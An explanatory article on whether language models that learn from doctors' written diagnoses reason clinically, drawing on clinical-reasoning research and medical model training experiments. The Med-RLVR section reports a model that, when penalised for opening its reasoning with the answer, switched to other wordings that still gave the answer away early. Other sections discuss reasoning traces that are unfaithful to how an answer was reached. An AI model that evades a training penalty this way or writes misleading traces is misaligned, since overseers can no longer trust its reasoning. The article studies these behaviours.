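# Can Language Models That Predict Human-Written Diagnoses Reason Clinically?

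## Clinical reasoning and how language models are trained

Clinical reasoning is the process by which a clinician gathers findings, forms and weighs possible diagnoses, and decides what to do next. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn medicine mostly by predicting text, and much of the medical text consists of diagnoses that doctors wrote down with their reasons. These models now do well on many written medical cases, but researchers disagree about whether they reason about the patient or only imitate how doctors write about their reasoning. They disagree partly because people who study doctors do not agree on what clinical reasoning is, so it helps to start with one case and what a doctor does with it.

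### A patient with a headache

A vignette is a short written patient case that teachers and examiners use. This one adapts an example from Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*:

> A young woman comes to a doctor's office holding the left side of her head. She says the headache started slowly. The pain is severe and throbbing, and light makes it worse. Her temperature is 38.7 °C.

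In the original version, the physician thinks of migraine almost at once because the patient's age, the one-sided pain and the slow start fit. A few questions about throbbing and sensitivity to light would normally settle the diagnosis. But an unexpected fever makes him also consider a brain abscess (a pocket of infection inside the brain), and he now has to choose between the two explanations.

Lubarsky and colleagues end the case roughly there, but it could plausibly continue as follows. The physician sums up the problem as "young woman, gradual one-sided headache, now febrile" and draws up a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain her findings: abscess, meningitis, or migraine with an unrelated viral infection. He asks about recent ear, sinus or dental infections and checks for a stiff neck. Then he orders a brain scan, which will distinguish abscess from migraine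 better than any further question. If the scan shows a walled-off collection of fluid, he starts antibiotics and calls a neurosurgeon. If it shows nothing, abscess becomes less likely, but meningitis remains possible because a scan can look normal in meningitis, so the next test is a lumbar puncture.

Gruppen (2016), in *Clinical Reasoning*, describes the same loop in general terms. The physician combines what she knows with the first information about the patient to form a picture of the problem, then uses that picture to decide what to find out next. She revises the picture and repeats the process until she is confident enough to diagnose or treat, which doesn't require certainty. For example, a doctor who suspects an abscess may well start antibiotics before confirming it.

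### How clinicians get from findings to a diagnosis

The oldest psychological account treats diagnosis as hypothesis testing. In the early 1970s research groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched experienced doctors and students interview standardised patients, people who present a scripted case. At Michigan State the participants thought aloud. At McMaster they watched a videotape of the interview afterwards and recalled what they had been thinking. As Norman (2005) recounts in *Research in clinical reasoning*, both groups saw clinicians produce several hypotheses within minutes and then collect data to rule them in or out. (Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, prescribes how far each finding should move the list, but few clinicians seem to apply it in daily practice.)

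But everyone did this, including students. Experts had better hypotheses, though no more of them and no sooner, and the accuracy of those early guesses strongly predicted whether the final answer was correct. Success on one case also only weakly predicted success on the next, with correlations between cases typically ranging from 0.1 to 0.3. Researchers call this content specificity. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, note that it holds even within one specialty, and they conclude that there is no general reasoning skill for medical schools to teach.

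Decades of research on doctors found very little evidence of a general reasoning ability separate from medical knowledge. A language model whose diagnostic success depends heavily on stored medical knowledge is therefore not obviously different, in that respect at least, from a good physician. Content specificity also means that performance on a handful of vignettes poorly predicts performance on the next one. That finding comes from studies of people, and we shouldn't assume that models are more consistent without testing them.

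According to illness script theory, experts store what they know about a disease as a script that covers who gets it, how it arises and how it presents. The woman's age, posture and words would activate the physician's migraine script, mostly without his awareness, and lead him to expect throbbing pain and sensitivity to light. He may also assume that sleep relieves the headache and never ask, because that is the script's default. The fever matters because it does not fit the script.

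Schmidt and Mamede describe how such scripts develop. Junior students explain symptoms one at a time through causal mechanisms, and later they compress whole chains of mechanisms into a label. In one experiment with the case of a patient who had an infected heart valve and sepsis, students reasoned step by step from contaminated syringes to the symptoms, whereas experts used the concept "sepsis". Norman compares this to memorising the answer to 14 × 14 so that you no longer need the rules of multiplication. Experts can still reason with the mechanisms, however. On very difficult kidney cases, expert nephrologists used far more basic science than novices did and were much more successful.

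In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) calls dual-process theory the dominant model of diagnostic reasoning. The theory distinguishes a fast, intuitive mode that recognises patterns from a slow, deliberate mode that tests hypotheses. The evidence does not strongly support the popular view that the fast mode is to blame for diagnostic errors and that more deliberation is the remedy. Sánchez reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at removing biases has had inconsistent effects. By contrast, Schmidt and Mamede point to an experiment in which physicians resisted bias better after learning the features that distinguish similar-looking diseases.

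### Pattern recognition in experts

Doctors do a great deal of pattern matching, which critics often say is all that language models do. In diagnosis, pattern recognition means matching a case to remembered cases or scripts without working through steps. In *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis*, Elstein and Schwarz (2002) think it likely that experienced physicians reserve explicit hypothesis testing for difficult cases. Their concession carries some weight because Elstein had led the Michigan State research that made hypothesis testing famous. Schmidt and Mamede cite experiments in which radiologists detected abnormalities in images with about 70% accuracy after 200 milliseconds, which leaves no time to reason step by step.

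People have long disagreed about whether such recognition counts as reasoning. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* quotes Christine McGuire's 1985 objection that if diagnoses simply "pop" into a clinician's head within moments of meeting the patient, the process looks more like matching templates than forming hypotheses. Gruppen considers pattern recognition a form of clinical reasoning, but he reports that some educators still refuse to count "mere" pattern recognition because it bypasses conscious effort.

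In practice, recognizing a diagnosis and deliberating about it are hard to separate. *The decision-making processes of UK general practice nurse prescribers* describes nurses thinking aloud over staged cases. One nurse, told of a week of pain on the right side of the chest with painful spots, immediately said "Shingles". The nurses also knew that a first guess can mislead, and they deliberately reviewed their thinking to keep other diagnoses open.

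The quality of pattern recognition depends on which features drive the match. Schmidt and Mamede cite experiments in which a recently seen case pulled clinicians towards the same diagnosis even when the two cases shared only something irrelevant, such as the patient's occupation. A physician who wrongly diagnoses migraine in the febrile woman because she resembles last week's migraine patient is matching a pattern, and so is one who recognises fever with a new, severe headache as dangerous. Knowing that a model matches patterns is therefore less useful than knowing whether the match depends on findings that bear on the diagnosis, and whether anything corrects it when one finding does not fit.

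### The trouble with defining clinical reasoning

Medical educators have tried to agree on a definition of clinical reasoning and mostly failed. Gruppen says that no generally accepted definition exists, and he worries that the term becomes useless if it covers any thinking a physician does about patients. Young, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Drawing boundaries*, describe having to interrupt a literature review because they could not agree on a definition. Each member then wrote one down, and the definitions differed.

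Young, Thomas and colleagues (2020) had pairs of reviewers independently decide which papers to include in their review, *Mapping clinical reasoning literature across the health professions*. Each pair judged seven papers, and agreement ranged from 14% (one paper) to 71% (five papers). The team eventually kept all 625 papers. Only 37% of them used the phrase "clinical reasoning", and the reviewers counted 110 other terms for it. Some terms named a skill, some a process, and some an outcome such as a correct diagnosis.

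*Teaching clinical reasoning in medical education* reports that educators interviewed at two British universities gave distinct personal definitions of clinical reasoning, but these shared a core of collecting and interpreting clinical information to form a differential diagnosis and a plan. That core is close to Gruppen's loop. It doesn't specify whether the steps are conscious, so it covers both the radiologist's diagnosis at a glance and the slow work-up of a fever.

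Confusing the process of clinical reasoning with its outcome causes real problems when judging a machine. People who define clinical reasoning as diagnostic accuracy will take a high test score as proof that the machine can do it. But if clinical reasoning is a process, the score doesn't establish whether the machine reasons clinically.

### How a model learns from the same case

Next-word prediction is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which may be a piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the word that came next in the text more probable. For a text of words w₁, w₂, …, training reduces the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the model gave to wₜ after seeing all the earlier words.

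Suppose someone has published the headache case, ending with "the scan confirmed a brain abscess". If the model gives "abscess" a probability of 0.6 after "brain", the penalty for that word is about 0.5. At a probability of 0.05, the penalty is about 3. The same formula applies to every word, including "the", and it uses only the probability the model gave to the published word, whatever the patient actually had. If the published diagnosis were wrong, training would push the model towards the wrong word just as strongly. But a model that has learned the connection between fever, headache and abscess will predict this sentence better than one that has not, so the objective does somewhat favour medical knowledge.

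Supervised fine-tuning continues training on selected examples. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) describes it as training on inputs paired with correct outputs. The input would be the vignette, and the output might be a physician's paragraph explaining that fever argues against simple migraine, followed by "brain abscess". The model learns to reproduce that response word by word, so it learns the physician's phrasing along with the inference. The training signal does not indicate which of the two matters.

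In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the version Sim and Chen explain, people compare responses, and a second, smaller model learns to predict their preferences and scores the responses. These preferences are only a rough guide to correctness. For example, a reader who overlooked a patient's fever might prefer a fluent explanation of migraine, even though the fever suggests a different diagnosis.

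Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces preference with an automatic check of the answer. The model might write eight responses to the vignette, five ending in "brain abscess" and three in "migraine". A program compares each ending with the reference diagnosis in the answer key, which a human has usually written. Training then makes the five matching responses more likely and the other three less likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer (an outcome reward), a response that reached "brain abscess" by a lucky guess gets the same reward as one that used the fever properly. A process reward depends on the quality of the steps. Both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning adjust a model that has already been trained on an enormous amount of text.

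### What medical writing leaves out

The medical text in training data comes in several kinds, and each presents diagnosis differently. Textbooks usually start with a disease, such as brain abscess, and list its findings, such as fever and headache, whereas a doctor starts with the findings and has to identify the disease. Case reports follow a patient through time, but their authors already know the outcome and tend to choose unusual cases. Exam explanations give explicit reasons for one answer and against the others, but they describe tidy cases in which an examiner chose every detail. Clinical notes are closest to practice, but they are terse, and doctors write them for colleagues, insurers and sometimes lawyers. Privacy rules also keep most of them off the open web.

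None of these records the clinician's thinking as it happened. The note on the woman with the headache might read "headache and fever, scan shows abscess, antibiotics started". It would probably not mention that the physician was sure for the first minute that she had migraine, or that he never asked whether sleep helped. Educators know that notes leave out reasoning. Gruppen lists a method called chart-stimulated recall, in which an examiner goes through a clinician's own notes and asks what reasoning lay behind them.

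Asking clinicians how they reached a diagnosis does not reveal all of their reasoning. *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, an eye-tracking experiment, notes in its introduction that clinicians are not fully aware of the steps they take, because reasoning is fast and partly unconscious. Experts mention little basic science when they think aloud, but Schmidt and Mamede report that indirect measures show they use it. A doctor's written reasons are therefore partly a report of that reasoning and partly a reconstruction that makes the conclusion persuasive to a reader.

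This training material contains many conclusions and justifications but little of the search that came before them. That gives us reason to suspect that a model trained on it learns the form of a justification without the reasoning behind it. This is far from proof, because the model could in principle infer some of the missing steps from patterns in findings and outcomes across many cases.

### Three questions to keep apart

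Suppose a model reads the vignette and answers "brain abscess", after a paragraph that cites the fever. There are three different things to ask about it:

- Does the model reach sound conclusions on new cases?
- Does it get there by steps that use the evidence?
- Does its reasoning trace, the steps it writes before its answer (also called its chain of thought), report those steps?

The word "new" matters in the question about conclusions because a model may remember cases from its training data. The article by Lubarsky and colleagues is freely available online, so a model may well have trained on it and may connect this patient with an abscess from memory. Researchers call it contamination when the training data include test cases or their answers. A correct answer to a contaminated case shows little about how the model would do with a new patient.

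One can test whether the model used the evidence by changing it. If the temperature is 36.8 °C and everything else stays the same, migraine should return to the top of the list of diagnoses. A model that still answers "abscess" was not relying on the fever, even if its written reasoning cited it. A model can pass this test without putting its steps into words, just as a radiologist can reason without doing so. Sim and Chen make a similar distinction between a reasoning outcome, which is the conclusion, and reasoning behaviour, which is the flow of logic that leads to it. They complain that the great majority of work on medical models evaluates only outcomes.

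A trace is faithful if it accurately reports what produced the answer, and load-bearing if changing its content changes the answer. A trace can be load-bearing without being fully faithful. Suppose someone edits the trace to say that the patient has no fever, and the model switches its answer to migraine. The answer depended on the trace, but the trace may still have left out something else that influenced the answer, such as a hint in the wording of the question.

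Scoring how good a trace looks does not establish whether it is faithful. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) call what they score "expressed clinical reasoning" and say that a score is a judgement about the response, not direct evidence of the model's internal process. Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026) make the same reservation in *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, where they plan to compare six models, each with and without extended thinking, against experts and students. They expect results in winter 2027.

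An unfaithful trace does not prove that the model ignored the evidence. Many expert physicians reach correct diagnoses from the right findings and then give an incomplete account of how they did it. It is just as easy to mistake a convincing trace for proof that the model used the evidence, since a student can copy a diagnosis from a neighbour and then write out steps that an examiner would praise.

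## Arguments about what predicting doctors' text can teach

Some researchers think the training objective alone settles much of the question. Optimists argue that a model can't predict medical text very well without learning how diseases produce their findings. Sceptics answer that medical text is the wrong material because it leaves out the patient and most of the doctor's thinking. Both sides have good arguments, but experiments are still needed.

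### Predicting the end of a case

The best-known optimistic argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in a 2023 conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive. His example, transcribed in the blog post *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?*, is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective announces the murderer's name, and the model has to predict it. Grammar and style aren't enough to identify the murderer, so a model that keeps getting better at predicting the name must be getting better at following the story. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), a write-up of the same conversation, quotes his general claim that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

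A case report has a similar structure, with the findings first and the diagnosis near the end. To predict the diagnosis well, a model may have to infer which disease caused the findings. Sim and Chen call this kind of inference abductive, meaning it goes from the evidence to its most likely explanation.

Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the hypothetical example of doctors who record case histories of a new disease that none of them understands. The doctors only have to write down what happened to each patient, while a model has to predict it and would do so better if it learned a pattern that the doctors had missed.

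The argument is weakest on how good the prediction has to be. A model can do fairly well by learning the habits of a genre, since crime writers often choose an unlikely murderer and medical journals often publish cases of rare diseases. Sutskever's claim, made to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023, was that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Training also rewards better diagnostic predictions only slightly. In the earlier example, raising the probability of "abscess" from 0.05 to 0.6 cut the penalty by about 2.5. Averaged over a 500-word report, that is 0.005 per word, and a model might gain as much by predicting the phrasing slightly better.

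Still, small gains add up over millions of reports, and once a model has learned the phrasing, its remaining gains come from the hard words. It seems reasonable to expect enough training to produce some modelling of disease, but we can't tell from the argument how much a particular model has acquired. When asked whether GPT-4 could reason, Sutskever himself suggested, according to NVIDIA, that reasoning is hard to define and that the ability might still lie ahead. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

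Cases in which a report's style and its findings suggest different diagnoses would help show whether a model uses the findings. Suppose a report reads like the write-up of a rare tropical disease, but the findings fit ordinary pneumonia. A model that reliably answers "pneumonia" on new cases like this is using more than the conventions of journal case reports.

### Why intermediate steps can help

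Writing out steps can improve a model's answer even though it adds no new information about the patient. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute this benefit to how facts are grouped in text. Most documents cover a few closely related topics, so some pairs of facts appear together very often in training text and others almost never do. Writing out steps lets a model connect facts that never appeared together in its training text.

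Suppose pharmacology texts mention that a certain diuretic lowers potassium, and cardiology texts mention that low potassium disturbs the heart rhythm, but no text mentions the diuretic and the rhythm together. The numbers here are invented:

- 30% of patients on the diuretic have low potassium.
- 20% of patients with low potassium have a disturbed rhythm, against 2% of patients with normal potassium.
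- 5% of all patients have low potassium.

If the diuretic affects the rhythm only through potassium, the risk for a patient taking it is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 7.4%. A model that answers directly can use only the overall rate, which is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 2.9%. A model that first writes "this drug may have lowered her potassium" can use both relations it learned.

Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for a chain of variables in which the model is trained only on neighbouring pairs. For two variables that never appear together in training, the idealised model's direct estimate gives every value the same probability. Its estimate through the intermediate variables is λ times the true probability plus (1 − λ) times that uniform probability. Because λ lies between 0 and 1, this second estimate has a smaller squared error, equal to (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate.

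They then trained small language models from scratch on samples from ten artificial networks, each with 100 variables. Each sample showed one cluster of closely connected variables, and 25 strongly related pairs per network never appeared together. The models did better on those pairs when they generated intermediate variables first, and they usually chose useful ones themselves. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help. Generating intermediate variables also made no substantial difference when the training samples showed nearly all the variables at once. Models that failed to learn a relation tended to give the overall frequency of the outcome. A clinical model that failed in the same way would give the most common diagnosis whatever the findings.

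Direct prediction, without intermediate steps, was already almost perfect for pairs that had appeared together in training. Fever, headache and abscess appear together in a great many medical texts, so a model may need no steps for such a case, just as an expert may recognise it at once. Any steps the model writes before its answer might then have no effect on that answer. Steps should help most with cases that combine facts from distant parts of medicine. If they help just as much on textbook presentations, this explanation is probably wrong for medical models.

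These were very simple worlds of yes-or-no variables. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with sentences. They invented a large set of fictional people, places and facts, and divided it among simulated experts who each knew one part. They then trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the experts' writing and asked it questions that required one fact from each of two experts. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote down the connecting fact first, it answered over 60% correctly.

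### Which documents models draw on

A model could also produce reasoning steps that look sound by retrieving them from a similar worked example in its training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this in Cohere's 7-billion- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models. They took 5 million training documents and estimated how much each one had raised or lowered the probability of the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. Measuring this exactly would mean retraining the model without each document in turn, which is too expensive, so they used a mathematical approximation called influence functions.

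The answers to factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answers to mathematical questions appeared there for 7.4% of questions with the smaller model and none with the larger, even though some of the answers were present elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show how to do the calculation. For example, documents that gave the method for finding the slope of a line in code or equations were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others.

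The authors describe this as evidence rather than proof. They searched only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents that mattered more, although they give several reasons to think they didn't. They also found that how the steps were formatted explained some of the similarity between questions.

Later work changed the training data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on specific kinds of data generated by explicit algorithms improves specific algorithmic skills. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained first on such abstract data then learned better from ordinary language, code and mathematics. Both results fit the idea that models can learn a procedure separately from the facts it applies to.

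It's less clear what this means for diagnosis, which has no single formula like the one for a slope. Ruis and colleagues mostly found no shared influence between different kinds of mathematical question, which is a little like content specificity in doctors. A medical model might similarly learn many narrow procedures, such as how to investigate low sodium or a fever after travel. One could test this by repeating the influence study with clinical vignettes. It would favour learned procedures if general guidance on fever with headache influenced the answers to many different cases, whereas retrieval would be the better explanation if near-copies of each case had the most influence.

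### Form without meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the classic sceptical argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They argue that a system that learns only from form, the observable marks of language, has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between those marks and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They illustrate the argument with a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. When the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus fails to help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

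Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, similarly write that in medicine, language models approximate a differential diagnosis without understanding the pathophysiology, the way a disease disrupts the body. They cite earlier work for this claim and don't test it. Their own calculation is about how many specialised diagnostic programs would be needed to cover medicine.

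The best reply is that a model may be able to draw sound conclusions without meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. Relations between words in medical text partly match relations between conditions in patients. A model that has learned that fever counts against simple migraine can apply this to a described patient, even if it has no experience of heat. Weighing findings that someone else has written down may not require contact with the patient, although gathering them at the bedside does.

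The bear example is also out of date. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, although the paper may well be in their training data. Many models also no longer learn from text alone; GPT-4, for example, could already read images in 2023. The argument would be somewhat more convincing if models interpreted "neck stiffness" correctly but made mistakes when a patient described the same symptom in unusual words. That would suggest they had learned how doctors use the phrase but little about the condition.

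### Reasons written after the decision

Another objection is that text can carry medical knowledge but may not be able to teach the process of diagnosis, because doctors' written reasons are partly reconstructed afterward. A doctor may settle on an abscess and only then write, "Fever makes simple migraine unlikely. Probable abscess."

A model can predict that note well by guessing the diagnosis early and then producing the reasons doctors usually give for it. A model that learned to do this would write convincing reasoning traces that had little to do with how it chose the answer. Better prediction would not fix the problem, because the model would be getting better at imitating after-the-fact justification. Sutskever might answer that a strong enough predictor would infer the doctor's unwritten search for the diagnosis, but it could do so only where that search affected the text.

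But in published clinicopathological conferences, a physician usually reasons through a difficult case before learning the final diagnosis. Medical text also includes scan and autopsy results, whether or not they support the doctor's argument. And a reason written down after the diagnosis can still be a good one. Fever, for example, is evidence against simple migraine. So it is plausible that models learn which findings support which diagnoses much better than they learn how to look for those findings. If so, they should do well on complete vignettes and worse when they have to decide what to ask next. Equal performance on both would be evidence against the objection.

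### Findings that never reach the page

Doctors also leave things they saw or felt out of their notes. Imagine 100 patients whose notes all say "headache, fever, looks unwell". In 30 of them, the doctor felt a stiff neck and didn't record it. Suppose 20 of those 30 have meningitis, and so does one of the other 70. The doctors could separate a group with a 67% risk from one with a risk of about 1%. The best prediction from the notes alone is 21% for everyone, and more notes of the same kind won't improve it.

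A perfect reasoner who had only the notes would also answer 21%, because the notes lack the information needed to do better. The missing findings therefore do not show that a model reasons badly about what it has. They do give it less practice connecting the stiff neck with the outcome, though textbooks partly make up for this.

A more worrying possibility is that the model learns to infer the diagnosis from the doctor's actions rather than the patient's findings. If the same note adds "lumbar puncture ordered", meningitis becomes more likely, because the doctor presumably had a reason to order the test. A model can use that clue without knowing the reason. One could test for this by removing the doctors' orders from a set of cases while keeping every finding about the patient. If the model's accuracy fell much further than that of physicians who read the same shortened cases, the model was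 probably relying on the doctors' judgement.

### Can an imitator beat its sources?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show in *Transcendence* that a model can score higher than the best of the experts who produced its training data, which they call "transcendence". Imitating doctors therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a model from becoming better than they are, though people often claim it does.

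In their basic set-up, the experts all face the same range of questions, and a perfectly trained model learns the average of their answers. If it picks answers in proportion to the probabilities it learned, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best one. The result changes at a low temperature setting, which makes the model nearly always choose its most probable answer and so amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

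Suppose three doctors each diagnose correctly 70% of the time and make independent errors. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A model that had learned perfectly from all three would score 70% if it sampled diagnoses in proportion to how often the doctors gave them, and 78.4% if it always gave their most common answer.

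Zhang and colleagues used chess to test whether a model can outplay the people it imitates. They trained small models on Lichess games between players below a chosen rating. At very low temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, probably because individual players' blunders cancelled out there. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers think this is because the stronger players' games were too alike, and they measured less variety in the moves.

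### When doctors make the same mistake

Voting works because different people make different mistakes, but doctors often make the same one. For example, they may anchor, which means sticking to an early impression despite new evidence against it. Suppose one case in five has a misleading feature that makes every doctor anchor on the same wrong diagnosis. If each doctor is right on 87.5% of the other cases, with independent errors, each is right on 70% of all cases. A majority of three is then right on 95.7% of those other cases, or 76.6% of all cases.

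That is only slightly below 78.4%, but the gap grows as more doctors contribute:

| How the errors fall | Majority of three doctors | Majority of very many doctors |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 78.4% | close to 100% |
| One case in five misleads everyone | 76.6% | close to 80% |
| Every error shared | 70% | 70% |

Voting can even reduce accuracy. If 60% of doctors would anchor on migraine in the woman with the fever and the rest would correctly say abscess, a doctor chosen at random is right 40% of the time. The majority vote of a large group of such doctors is almost always wrong, and so is a model that gives their most common answer.

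Abreu and colleagues describe how a model can learn the right answer even where most people share a misconception, if those who know a subject write about it more than those who don't. In their experiments with fictional facts, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the material, but with enough experts who mostly kept to what they knew, the model became almost perfectly accurate. Medicine partly meets this condition, since neurologists presumably write more about brain abscesses than dermatologists do. But expert writing doesn't correct errors that the specialists share, and these can also get into the answer keys that developers use in later training.

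The useful test cases are therefore conditions that most doctors, including specialists, misdiagnose in the same way until an autopsy or a later test corrects them. If a model beats doctors on these cases, and its training text did not contain the corrections, majority voting can't explain its advantage. If it beats doctors only on other cases, majority voting may fully explain its advantage.

### What accuracy leaves open

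A clerk could take the majority answer of the three doctors and be right 78.4% of the time without reading a single case. So diagnosing more accurately than the doctors who wrote its training text doesn't show that a model reasons. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues say that low temperature removed errors in their chess models, and that they present no evidence that it produced new abstract reasoning.

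Learning by predicting text also does not rule out that a model can reason, because the objective scores the model's predictions and does not specify how the model arrives at them. Prystawski and colleagues trained their models only on prediction, yet those models connected variables that they had never seen together. Zhang and colleagues never gave their chess models the rules, yet one model's internal representations of already decided games differed from its representations of openings. Finding out whether medical models represent diagnoses in a comparable way requires experiments on the networks themselves.

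## Training experiments: copying written reasoning against rewarding right answers

Researchers can find out what a training method teaches by training copies of one model in different ways and comparing the results. In medicine, they have mostly compared supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Outsiders can't retrain the largest commercial models, so this evidence comes from much smaller open models, which newer ones had overtaken by late 2026. Most of the experiments measure only accuracy on exam questions, but a few also score the reasoning steps.

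### Copying a search for the answer

Researchers often compare later models with HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model from December 2024. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, started with 192,000 multiple-choice exam questions. They dropped short questions, questions that three small models all answered correctly, and questions without a single clear answer. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite the rest as open questions, which left 40,000 "verifiable problems" with one reference answer each. In one problem, a 51-year-old man has worsening breathlessness, an irregular heart rhythm and an enlarged, weak left ventricle. The task is to name the cause, and the correct answer is a long-standing fast heart rhythm.

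For half of the problems, GPT-4o also produced the reasoning that the smaller model would copy:

1. GPT-4o writes some reasoning and an answer.
2. A second GPT-4o prompt, the verifier, compares the answer with the reference.
3. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4o tries again with a randomly chosen strategy, such as taking a new approach, going back to an earlier step, or checking or correcting its work.
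4. Once the answer is right, GPT-4o rewrites the whole search as one flowing passage, with words such as "hmm" and "wait".

The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these passages, then used the other half of the problems for reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0.1, and a response with no reasoning before the answer 0. GPT-4o added some of the hesitation in the traces as a matter of style, and the verifier checked only whether a trace reached the reference answer. The team reviewed 200 of the verifier's decisions and found that about 95% were correct. Simple text matching was right only 70–75% of the time because many diseases have several names.

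Chen and colleagues also trained versions of the model on simpler material. The table gives these versions' accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

| What the model copied | Average response (tokens) | After copying | After reward as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 58.7% | – |
| Correct exam options only | – | 60.0% | – |
| GPT-4o's final responses, without traces | 82 | 65.2% | 66.4% |
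| GPT-4o's simple traces | 281 | 66.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o's searched traces | 712 | 69.0% | 72.6% |

Copying the correct options barely helped. Copying GPT-4o's responses without traces gained 6.5 points, compared with 10.3 for copying the searched traces, so much of the benefit probably came from GPT-4o's medical knowledge or its way of explaining an answer. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, copying the searched traces did slightly worse than copying the plain responses (57.9% against 58.1%). The searched traces were also much longer, which gave the model more text to work through before answering, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this length from the effect of the traces' content.

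### Rewarding the answer alone

AlphaMed, from May 2025, learned without any example traces. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, took the same Llama 3.1 models and gave a reward of 1 for the correct option letter and 0 for anything else. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training compares each response with the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

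Here rᵢ is the reward for response i, and training favours responses with a positive A. In the earlier example, where five of eight responses to the headache case ended in "brain abscess", the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct response gets an A of about +0.77, and each wrong one gets about −1.29.

The 8-billion-parameter AlphaMed scored 76.2% on MedQA, compared with 72.6% for HuatuoGPT-o1 at the same size. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set of expert-level questions, AlphaMed scored 22.1%, HuatuoGPT-o1 16.8%, and the original Llama model 13.0%. The two projects trained on different selections of questions, so training without written reasoning may not explain AlphaMed's lead. But the result shows that a model can match HuatuoGPT-o1 on these exams without copying GPT-4o's reasoning.

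AlphaMed also wrote numbered steps, although the reward depended only on the final letter. Liu and colleagues started from a version of Llama that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. They had asked it to "reason step by step" to grade the difficulty of their training questions, so it could evidently write steps before they rewarded it. Their conclusion that reasoning can emerge "purely" through reinforcement learning is therefore too strong.

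*Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, February 2025) reports an experiment that is cleaner in this respect. The researchers trained the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, which had no instruction tuning, with a reward that depended only on its answers. The rewarded model did about as well on MedQA as a fine-tuned copy, and about 8 points better on 818 health questions from a different benchmark. However, the fine-tuned copy had learned only to output answers and could not write any reasoning first. The experiment therefore compares answering after some reasoning with answering immediately, and does not show whether copying good written reasoning would have worked as well.

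Early in training, the rewarded model's traces didn't follow the required format. The model then wrote long explanations, followed by shorter ones. Later it began to open its reasoning with statements such as "The correct answer is C" and to explain the choice afterwards. When the researchers penalised this, the model used other wordings that gave the answer away early. They saw no sign of it checking its own work. Stating the answer before the explanation looks a lot like the doctor's note that gives reasons for a decision already made, although word order alone can't show whether the answer depended on the trace.

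Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedVLThinker*, come closer to a direct comparison. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which can read images, on the same set of text-only medical questions. They trained one copy to reproduce reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written for those questions, and rewarded another for correct answers. On six benchmarks of questions about medical images, the original model averaged 53.5%, the copy trained on traces 43.8%, and the copy rewarded for correct answers 54.9%.

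Rewarding right answers did better here, but it improved on the untrained model by only 1.4 points. The large drop from copying may have more to do with the images, because a model that imitates long explanations of text-only questions might learn to rely less on images. Fine-tuning on traces for image questions left accuracy roughly unchanged, which fits that explanation.

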